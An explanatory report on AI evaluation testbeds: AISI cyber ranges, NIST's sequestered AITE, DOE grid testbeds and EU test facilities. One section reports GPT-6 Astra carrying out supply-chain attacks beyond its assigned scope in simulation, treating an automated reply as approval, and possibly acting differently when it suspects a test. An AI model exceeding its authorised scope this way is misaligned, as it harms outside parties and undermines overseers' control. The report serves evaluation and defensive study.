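With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely, since the earlier checkpoint had never finished that range.

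These scores also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would do better with more. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

AISI's shorter cyber tasks have almost become too easy to measure the best models. For these, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even with the cap, the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and the two newest models then beat that trend. At a steady doubling time of $d$ months, making the tasks $k$ times longer keeps a test useful for roughly another

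$$d \cdot \log_2 k$$

months. With $d = 4.7$, tasks twice as long would last under five months, and tasks ten times as long about 16 months.

### Zero Energy, a harder range

AISI responded by building harder ranges, including Zero Energy. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had solved it by December 1, 2026, when AISI published the results.

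AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two main differences between Zero Energy and an older range, The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route through it, as AISI had in The Last Ones. The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network, and it had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about.

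Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty.

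The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reported that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The testers misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. This made the range easier than intended. AISI plans to fix the error and to test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The error weakens the claim that the models could get in from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error does not explain why the newer models did so much better. All runs took place without internet access.

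### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones lacks active defenders and defensive software that companies often use. It also does not penalize the agent for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it had already been given access.

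The lack of defenders changes how to read a success rate. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 30% success rate per attempt would have an 83% chance of getting through in five attempts. In a real company, a security team that noticed the first failure could close the way in before the attacker made the other four. A 30% success rate is therefore more alarming for an unmonitored network than for one with a good security team.

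Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but it still has no security team, and neither people nor AI respond to incidents. Help Net Security lists other omissions. AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services.

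Some of these omissions may make the range harder than a real network. Zero Energy has none of the old, neglected systems that build up in many companies, and no employees for an attacker to trick. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But he added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

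AISI regards the scores as a minimum because more money, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. But AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. This protection may not last, because open-weight models are not far behind and their users can run them without the developer's filters. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

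### Who can use the ranges

AISI's published accounts of The Last Ones describe tests AISI ran itself and mention no way for an outside team to apply. The range therefore fits none of the four levels of access, since even a trusted laboratory has no advertised route to it. AISI publishes the number of steps, estimated human time, token budget and scores, along with a paper about its two older ranges and a technical report on Zero Energy. Its posts on the results do not offer a working copy of either network.

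An outsider can buy something similar from SpecterOps, a US security company that helped AISI design and build its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made and custom ranges, which the company hosts. A customer could learn a lot about a model this way, but could not compare the model's score directly with AISI's unless the two ranges were the same.

AISI also tests some models in versions with reduced safeguards, which requires the developer's cooperation. Even someone with a copy of Zero Energy could not repeat AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra using only the public version of the model.

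The drawback of this arrangement is that the public has to trust AISI's results. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security design, which provides some check on the test's realism, but the NCSC and AISI are parts of the same government. Keeping the tests private makes it harder for later models to learn the solutions in training. This helps most with The Last Ones, which has a planted route that a published solution would reveal.

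### Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The range tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. In September 2026, AISI reported on a separate test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. AISI ran this test entirely in simulation, before the model's public release and with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off.

Each model's job was to run a security test with a limited scope. AISI counted how often it went further and completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

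The model may have misunderstood the limits of the job. To test this, AISI wrote new instructions stating that the job covered only named parts of the local environment. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

The model also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These requests make the models harder to compare. A careful employee would also ask first, and a human supervisor might have refused. But a model that takes a vague automatic reply as permission to attack outsiders is unsafe in any system where nobody reads its questions.

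AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently. This could bias the rate in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it believes nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a test. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would make such attacks on the real internet. It is better evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more prone to them than its predecessors under the same conditions, though this assumes that the models were about equally likely to notice the simulation.

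Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it is "possible" that the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, a view based partly on earlier incidents with other models. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, but AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary, and both could become less reliable as models improve. AISI found information from past incidents valuable for this kind of testing and believes it can scale up the method considerably. The method helps testers look for known kinds of failure, but AISI says finding new kinds remains an urgent and unsolved problem.

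## AITE, where models are tested on data their developers never see

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on sequestered data, meaning test data that the models' developers never see. Its main purpose is to prevent contamination. NIST announced AITE in July 2026, calling it a "sequestered testbed environment". AISI also keeps its cyber ranges private, but AITE has a public procedure for outsiders who want to take part.

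### How contamination inflates a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can truly solve 60% of the questions in a test, but has already seen 20% of them with their answers. If it remembers all of those and solves 60% of the rest, its score is

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 60 = 68\%$$

More generally, a model that truly solves a share $a$ of the questions and has seen a share $c$ of them gains $c(1-a)$, so weaker models gain more from the same exposure. At 20% exposure, a model that truly solves 30% of the questions would score 44%, while one that truly solves 90% would score 92%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking. An uncontaminated model that solves 65% of the questions would rank below the model with the inflated 68%, even though the uncontaminated model would do better on new questions.

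A tester who knew $c$ could recover the true score of 60% by computing $(0.68-0.2)/0.8$. But developers train on so much text that they often cannot tell how much of a test was in it. A model may also remember only some of the answers it has seen.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark with a contamination problem. Its 500 programming tasks come from public code repositories. For each one, the model has to fix a reported fault without seeing the tests that will check its work. The repositories also contain the original programmers' fixes, so a model may have read the solutions during training.

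*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for such memories in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 questioned each model over 15 turns per problem, and for the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identifier.

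Such memories can help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the programmers had introduced this setting in a later version of the software.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. It examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently. Its best-known figure, 59.4%, is the share of these with serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. These flaws can lower a score because correct fixes fail the tests. They also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has seen the original fix can reproduce what the tests require.

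OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. Sequestering the data would not have prevented this second failure. It keeps tasks out of training data, but it doesn't fix broken ones, and it prevents outside programmers from reading the tasks and finding the errors.

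### Data providers and model providers

One of the two ways to take part in AITE is to provide data. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, the provider learns how leading models perform on that data. For example, a hospital with unpublished scans could find out which models read them best without building its own testing system.

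A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs and scores. The provider learns how the model compares with others on the same data and metrics but does not see the questions. This differs from Dioptra, which users run themselves.

NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) describes a test of software that detects activities in video. Participants received the test set, ran their software on their own machines and sent NIST the outputs for scoring. Even without the answers, a participant in such a test can study the videos, label them by hand and train a later model on them. AITE avoids this by bringing the model to the data. This protection would fail if NIST sent the questions to a developer's own server, where the developer could save them.

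Other organisations withhold questions for the same reason. The company Scale AI does so with its chemistry test DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Even with sequestered data, developers can gain an unfair advantage in two ways. A data provider that also develops models could train one on its own test data. Developers can also submit many versions of a model and advertise the best score. Suppose 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 60%, take a 1,000-question test. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 63% by luck. The gain would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same questions, and NIST could reduce it further by limiting submissions.

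### How to take part

Participants must email NIST and accept a participation agreement and the evaluation rules. Models must also fit AITE's interface, the fixed format in which they receive inputs and return answers. NIST tests models first come, first served, as capacity allows. For model providers, this is close to the registered level of access.

NIST is more selective about data providers. In the early phases, it chooses them by how easy their tests will be to add and how much impact it expects. Like the review of NAIRR applications, this vetting is mainly a way to use limited capacity well.

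NIST plans four phases, with no dates attached:

1. In the initial phase, NIST accepts a "very limited number" of additional tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders.
2. In the second phase, it will accept a small number and widen the range of tasks and scoring methods.
3. In the third, it will accept a large number and scale up the testing.
4. In the last, it will keep adding tests and models in response to new needs.

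NIST eventually wants AITE to be fully automated and to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. For now, a developer who meets every condition may still have to wait.

NIST publishes the results on a leaderboard that gives each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says that NIST will also identify the organisations that submit models. Unlike Dioptra users, participants therefore cannot keep a bad score private. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

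### Protection of submissions

In the Q&A on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST promises to treat and protect submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is US government information that agencies must by rule protect from general release. Because it is not classified, people can handle it without a security clearance.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to safeguard CUI at all times, in a way that minimises the risk of unauthorised disclosure but gives authorised holders timely access. An authorised holder is a person, organisation or group permitted to designate or handle CUI. The Code also defines a "controlled environment" as a space with adequate physical or procedural controls, such as barriers. Agencies must follow further requirements when they mark, share or dispose of CUI, or decide that it no longer needs protection.

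This means NIST cannot leave a submitted model's weights on a shared drive that any employee can open, or pass them to another developer. The model's score is not protected, and NIST publishes it.

NIST makes this promise in the present tense, but its road map lists security sufficient for CUI among the things it intends AITE to have "in its full realization". Perhaps NIST can already protect what participants submit but is not yet ready to host another agency's sensitive operational data as a test; the two statements leave this unclear. A company with a valuable model, or a hospital with patient data, should ask which protections are in place before it sends anything.

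### The first three tests

AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". The evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026, but mid-month NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only the example model. News outlets have not reported any later results.

In all three tests, the model receives images and text, and a lower score is better. The last column of the table shows what a program could score without using the images.

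| Test | Number of trials | Example model's score | Score without the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or lower |
| Genomics | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Video events | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and engineers have to tune them by adjusting voltages. In this test, the model sees part of a chart of electrical measurements and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST takes the squared difference between each probability and the correct value, then averages the results. A program that always answered one third for each option would score at most

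$$\frac{(1-\tfrac13)^2+(\tfrac13)^2+(\tfrac13)^2}{3} \approx 0.22$$

The example model did worse than this, probably because it was often confident and wrong.

In the genomics test, the model is given an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of genetic variants that the image supposedly shows, and must classify the whole list as correct or incorrect. NIST averages two error rates: how often the model accepts a list with mistakes, and how often it rejects a correct one. Coin tosses would score about 0.50, as would a program that accepted every list. The example model's 0.56 is worse than random guessing, and with 10,000 images the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44.

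In the third test, the model sees three frames from a video and says whether they show a public safety event. A program that always answered "no" would score 1.00, so the example model's 0.07 looks excellent. But this number depends heavily on how NIST weights the errors:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\, P_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \cdot \frac{1-P_{\text{event}}}{P_{\text{event}}}$$

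Each $C$ is the penalty for one error, and $P_{\text{event}}$ is the assumed share of scenes with a real event, which NIST sets at 1%. According to the test plan, a false alarm counts 20 times as much as a miss, so $\beta$ is $20 \times 99 = 1{,}980$. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would then add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST used these weights, the example model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

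These are strange weights for an emergency service, which would usually rather check a few empty scenes than miss an emergency. NIST may have listed the two costs the wrong way round, and the plan also has a phrase about matching a "target individual" that was apparently left over from a different kind of test. With the costs swapped, $\beta$ would be 4.95, and a model with the same score could raise false alarms in up to 1.4% of the scenes without an event. NIST should clarify which costs it intended before anyone uses the leaderboard to choose a model for a dispatch centre.

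The example model is unlikely to have trained on these test sets, since NIST says they were created or collected in April 2026, months after the model's release. The timing gives no such assurance for newer models, so the secrecy of the data will matter more for them.

### Performance, not safety

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described AITE as a testing vehicle "focused on AI model safety analysis" and linked it to the government's agreements to test frontier models. MeriTalk described it more accurately, as a way to measure and compare performance.

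None of the first three tests includes an attacker. NIST does not alter the images to fool the model, try to extract its training data or ask it for dangerous instructions. In the third test, "public safety" refers to emergencies in the videos, not to the AI's behaviour. A model could rank first in all three tests and still fail when its input is changed slightly, or help a user make a poison.

NIST could use the same infrastructure to test robustness. For example, it could add noise to the DNA images, run the models again and publish the drop in accuracy. Developers would not know which changes to prepare for, so the test would be harder to game than a public one.

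Even as measures of performance, the scores apply to narrow conditions. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, so the error rate there may be higher than across the whole genome. The safety videos are scripted, and NIST filmed most of them from a distance. When a video does show an event, the three frames mark its start, middle and end, so someone has already found the event, which software watching a live camera would have to do itself.

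NIST warns participants not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, but says that some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many more datasets and tasks. It calculates the published margins of uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test images and measuring how much the score varies. For the quantum dots, this gives a range of 0.24 to 0.30. The range accounts for chance in the selection of similar images for the test, but not for the effect of a different laboratory's devices or a harder task.

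## Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, testbeds for AI in the power grid

Mjölnir and Stormbreaker are testbeds for finding out how AI systems fail in the US power grid. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California developed them with CESER, the Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response. They launched Mjölnir in April 2026 to test models that support grid operation and planning. Stormbreaker, launched in July, tests language models and agents in power systems and operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers.

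Utilities have used statistics for years to forecast demand and plan maintenance, and AI can now also suggest actions to the people who run the grid. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025), a feature for Idaho National Laboratory, lists the risks, including plausible but wrong recommendations and attackers who tamper with the data or the model. At a workshop in Idaho that year, many vendors and equipment makers acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate such risks.

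### Comparing two forecasting models in Mjölnir

Users upload a model to Mjölnir and run adversarial tests on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something else fails. Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and by how much.

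Suppose a utility must choose between two models that forecast the next day's electricity demand. It uses the forecast to decide how many power stations to have ready. A forecast that is too high wastes money, while one that is too low may leave customers without power. The utility uploads both models and tests them on the same 1,000 hours of past data. The simulated attacker can alter some of the customers' smart meter readings, within a set limit, to push the forecast down.

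Researchers have studied this kind of attack for years. TeSER, an academic testbed, simulates stealthy attacks on models that forecast demand. According to *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (2020), such models are fairly accurate in normal conditions but highly vulnerable to these attacks.

The average error is not enough to judge the damage, because it treats high and low forecasts alike. Let $d_t$ be the actual demand in hour $t$, $\hat d_t$ the forecast, and $r$ the utility's reserve as a share of demand. The share of unsafe hours is

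$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat d_t < (1-r)\,d_t\big]$$

With a reserve of 7% and a demand of 2,000 megawatts, any forecast below 1,860 megawatts counts as unsafe. A forecast of 2,200 megawatts does not count as unsafe, although it is further from the actual demand than 1,860 is.

The testers measure leaked data by running the oracle attack from the Dioptra example on 1,000 household records, half of them from the training data. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

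| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on normal data | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Average error with one meter in five silent | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Average error under attack | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Unsafe hours under attack, out of 1,000 | 310 | 60 |
| Household records the attacker sorts correctly, out of 1,000 | 508 | 690 |

Model A would score 0.6 points higher than Model B on an ordinary accuracy test. Under attack, Model B does 2.5 points better and has 250 fewer unsafe hours. But Model B leaks information about the households in its training data, whereas an attacker trying to infer such information from Model A does hardly better than chance.

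Model B is probably the better choice if it runs inside the utility's control room. Few outsiders could query it there, but false meter readings could still reach it. A company that sells forecasts online has more reason to worry about the leak. It could ask the developer to retrain Model B on neighbourhood totals instead of household records, then repeat the tests to check that it is still robust.

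The margins are a fair comparison only if the attacker has the same allowance against both models and adapts the attack to each, as with the defences in Dioptra. The Department did not list Mjölnir's attacks in its announcement or explain how it calculates the results, so a utility should ask about both before relying on a comparison.

Unlike Dioptra's users, vendors have to upload their models, so they should also ask what happens to those models. NIST promises to protect models uploaded to AITE, but the Department made no such promise when it announced Mjölnir, and it did not say whether Livermore keeps a model after the test.

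### Configuration transfer

Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) names five factors besides the model that affect their performance: the system instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on how to do the task, the available tools and the environment. A traditional benchmark changes only the model. This is a good way to compare models, but the results do not show what will happen when a utility gives an agent different tools or moves it to another site.

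Stormbreaker's users can find out through configuration transfer, in which they change one or more of these components and measure the effect. Suppose an agent helps engineers find the causes of alarms at a substation. The testers give it 100 practice alarms in its usual setup, then repeat the test with one change at a time. These results are also invented.

| Change to the setup | Correct causes out of 100 |
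|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Reworded prompt | 82 |
| No troubleshooting guide | 79 |
| No tool for reading the state of the circuit breakers | 51 |
| A substation with different names for its equipment | 58 |

A fixed test would have produced only the 84. The other rows show that the agent depends heavily on one tool and on familiar names. The utility could make the agent stop working whenever that tool is unavailable, and test it separately at each substation before using it there. The drop from 84 to 82 may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

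Changing one component at a time can miss interactions between components. The troubleshooting guide might matter little while the breaker tool works but a great deal when it fails, because the guide explains how to work out the breakers' state from other readings. With six components and three options for each, testing every alternative separately takes 13 setups, including the original, while testing every combination takes 729.

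*RestoreBench* (2026), a similar public experiment, gives some idea of the cost. It covers seven language models on a common problem in grid planning. Engineers calculate the voltages and power flows throughout a grid with software that sometimes fails to settle on an answer. The models had to diagnose and fix such cases on two standard test grids. Each model worked as a chatbot, as a single agent and as part of a team of agents, so the researchers could vary the setup while keeping the model and the problem the same.

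They found a trade-off between solving more cases and using less computation. But they ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The full set of runs cost about $978 in model fees, and ten repetitions would cost nearly $10,000. A large utility could easily afford this, but the cost would rise quickly if it also varied the prompts and tools.

### Limit discovery

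In limit discovery, users make a scenario harder until the model fails. Suppose an attacker has falsified some sensor readings in a simulated substation, and an agent has to identify them. The users double the number of false readings at each level and give two agents ten attempts per level. The table shows how many attempts succeeded, using invented numbers.

| False readings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
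|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

A fixed test with two false readings would give both agents full marks. If the utility requires at least eight successes in ten, Agent C reaches its limit between four and eight false readings, and Agent D between eight and sixteen. The testers can narrow each range by repeatedly testing its midpoint. Finding a limit near 100 this way would take about 14 levels, compared with about 100 if they added one false reading at a time. This method works only if the task gets steadily harder as false readings are added.

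Fixed tests also become too easy as models improve, which happened with AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Limit discovery delays this because testers can raise the difficulty as long as they can produce harder cases and check the answers.

The limit applies only to the kind of difficulty that the testers increased. Agent D can handle eight crude false readings but might miss two that an attacker has made to look normal. When an agent fails but reports that it is unsure, an engineer can take over. If it confidently names the wrong sensors instead, the engineer may shut down healthy equipment. Testers should therefore read the failed attempts near the limit as well as count them.

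Inspect's users can have a language model mark an answer, but this is risky when the answer is a plan for running a grid. A well-written plan may still overload a line, and neither a language model nor a person skimming the explanation is likely to notice. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) therefore uses a program to recalculate the physics of each proposed solution and list any limits the solution breaks, and the agent's explanation doesn't affect the score.

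Scoring only the final answer may not be enough either. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on studies of how a grid would cope with equipment failures. The agents differed in how well they found the most serious failures, how they used a limited number of checks, whether they repeated checks needlessly and whether they supported their reports with evidence. The Department has not explained how Stormbreaker scores agents, but a utility would want to know whether an agent's plan works and how the agent arrived at it.

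Operators can also use Stormbreaker to study how useful AI would be to an attacker. Limit discovery could show how strong a site's defences must be before an attacking agent fails, and configuration transfer could show which tools make the agent more dangerous. These results would also be useful to criminals, which would be a good reason to restrict access to the testbed or its results, although the Department does not give this reason.

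### Who can use the two testbeds

The Department designed Mjölnir for utilities, grid operators, vendors, AI companies, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". It describes a similar range of users for Stormbreaker and gives an email address for organisations that want a demonstration or a collaboration. Neither announcement includes admission criteria, and FedScoop's report on Mjölnir's launch does not explain how an organisation qualifies.

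The email address belongs to AI-FORTS, a CESER programme that covers defence against AI-enabled attacks, the use of AI for defence, and the security of AI systems. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists national laboratories, utilities, operators of industrial control systems, universities and research institutes as the programme's current partners. This suggests that new users get access by arranging a collaboration with CESER, not by filling in a standard form.

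Access to both testbeds is probably at the vetted level, since somebody has to decide who is "qualified". A small software company cannot tell in advance whether it would be accepted, how long the decision would take, what the test would cost or whether it could keep a bad result private.

The announcements also include no test results, and none appear to be public. The Department has described a sensible way to test AI for the grid but has not yet shown that either testbed found a weakness that a utility or vendor then fixed.

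### The Department's other AI testbeds

The Department of Energy's overview, *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, lists AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. Most are for testing computing hardware, which ranges from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes and includes chips modelled on the brain. Researchers use these testbeds to find out which designs run AI fastest or with the least energy.

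Some staff also use these machines to red-team AI models. The Department has separate systems for open science, controlled unclassified information and classified data, and the nuclear weapons laboratories do some of their testing in secret. Outside researchers can apply to the host laboratory to use some of the testbeds, but others are available only through joint projects.

### Getting an account at Argonne

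Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has published the access procedure for its AI Testbed in much more detail than Livermore has. The testbed is run by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which also runs the laboratory's supercomputers. It is for testing chips, not safety, but the procedure shows what a national laboratory may require of outside users.

A researcher first proposes a project for particular machines, such as those made by Cerebras, Graphcore or Groq. ALCF's *Cerebras CS-3 and SambaNova SN40L Systems Now Available to Users* says proposals are welcome all year from researchers "with proven problems to solve". An approved project receives an allocation, a share of the machine's time. The ALCF instructions tell team members to apply for accounts only after the project has its allocation.

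According to ALCF's *Request an account*, applicants give their legal name, employer, work address and citizenship, select their project and accept the terms. The project leader must approve the request before ALCF staff process it. The leader also vouches for the applicant's identity, and ALCF's *Account Sponsorship & Retention Policy* warns leaders not to "rubber stamp" applications.

Users also need a token that generates login passcodes. ALCF offers a phone app or a small device sent by post, and support staff must enable the device before it works. In 2020, according to ALCF's *Get Started*, users had to phone the service desk to verify their identity and activate the token. The current instructions do not mention an identity check by phone.

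Under a Department order, people who are not US citizens need authorisation before they can use the machines through a computer account or visit the site. ALCF asks these applicants for a passport number, US immigration documents and a CV, and staff may request further proof of identity. Extending an authorisation can take from a few days to several months, according to ALCF's *Accounts and Access FAQ*. A project that depends on foreign researchers may therefore start late or have to pause.

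ALCF continues to check users after giving them access. Most outside users must renew their accounts every year with the project leader's approval, and ALCF disables an account if its holder's foreign-national paperwork expires. It deletes an inactive account's files after 90 days. ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory’s Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) forbids sharing accounts or tokens, requires users to report security breaches, and makes project leaders responsible for overseeing their teams.

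Account holders can use one system, Metis, without a separate allocation. A newcomer still has to propose a project or join one, because every ALCF account must belong to a project that already has an allocation.

This procedure gives Argonne a good idea of who is using its machines and why. It would not settle the questions that matter most to a vendor at Livermore, such as who can see an uploaded model or its results. The Department's order on foreign nationals may affect some of Mjölnir's users too, but the Department has not said whether it applies to people who only upload a model.

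### The ARIES Cyber Range and physical test grids

At the ARIES Cyber Range, researchers can attack an AI model in an emulated energy system connected to real equipment. The range belongs to the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes the range as a safe and isolated environment for red teaming AI models.

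One project there concerns inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. An attacker who controlled many inverters at once could disturb the local supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is leading development of AI tools to detect and counter such attacks. These tools could also become targets, so NLR attacks them in the range to look for weaknesses, as NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* explains. NLR and Cornell Tech are also working with the AI's developers on a structured method for this red teaming.

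The project's next phase includes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real devices respond to a simulated grid. These tests can reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss. For example, a detector might recognise an attack correctly but too late for the inverters to respond.

NLR is also building Cyber-GOAT, an AI tool that autonomously carries out red-team attacks on operational technology. Outside organisations can use NLR's facilities through a partnership agreement with the laboratory.

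Other laboratories are preparing similar tests. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced STAISYS, a project to attack AI placed in emulated energy systems. The researchers plan to run experiments at scale and calculate the uncertainty in the results, which single runs like those in *RestoreBench* do not allow.

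Idaho National Laboratory can also run tests on a full-scale physical grid that handles up to 138 kilovolts, as much as many real transmission lines. It plans to use this grid for a voluntary programme that tests AI for grid operators. When Huffman described the programme in August 2025, its working groups still had to develop the test procedures. Physical tests are slower and more expensive than simulations, so it makes sense to run thousands of attacks in software first and repeat only the few that seem most dangerous on the physical grid.

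## The European Union's testing and experimentation facilities

The European Union co-funds four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), where companies can test AI products on farms, in hospitals, on production lines and in cities. The operators publish more than the US energy laboratories do about who may use their sites, how they set prices and who owns the results.

### Four networks of test sites

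The four networks are agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. TNW (2023) reported that CitCom.ai focuses on power, connectivity and mobility. All four started on January 1, 2023, with five years of support. The European Office of Cyprus's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry* puts the EU's share of the €220 million at half. The rest comes from sources such as national and regional governments and the partners' own resources, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network.

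Each network consists of "nodes", which are groups of test sites, often in one country. According to TEF-Health's *About*, the network has nine nodes with 52 partners at 32 sites. The partners include hospitals, universities and established testing bodies such as TÜV in Germany and LNE in France.

The facilities are for products that already work in the laboratory but are not yet on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, defines this stage as Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system in normal use). It is hard to tell when a company is ready, which the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network called a central challenge after a webinar with the facilities. A company that comes too early may pay for a field trial to find a fault that a laboratory test would have shown.

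### A weeding robot from application to report

Suppose a small company has built a robot that uses a camera to tell weeds from bean plants and hoes out the weeds. The company applies to agrifoodTEF by describing its technology, the intended use and the target market. The network matches it with suitable experts and sites, and the two sides agree on the services and sign a contract.

agrifoodTEF's *Execution of physical testing* describes the next steps. The company and the testers spend two to four weeks settling the environment, which is where the robot will work, and the protocol, which lists the tests and how to carry them out. They also need metrics for judging the results. The company can design the environment and protocol itself or buy help with either. Agronomists and engineers then assist with the trial, and agrifoodTEF sells data collection and analysis as further services.

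The same page gives the example of a test field for a weeding robot in northern Italy. It has six 10-metre rows of beans, three in full sun and three in the shade of trees. Within each group, the density of chamomile, the weed in the test, increases from one row to the next. Just before the trial, workers pull out other weeds by hand to keep them from affecting the result.

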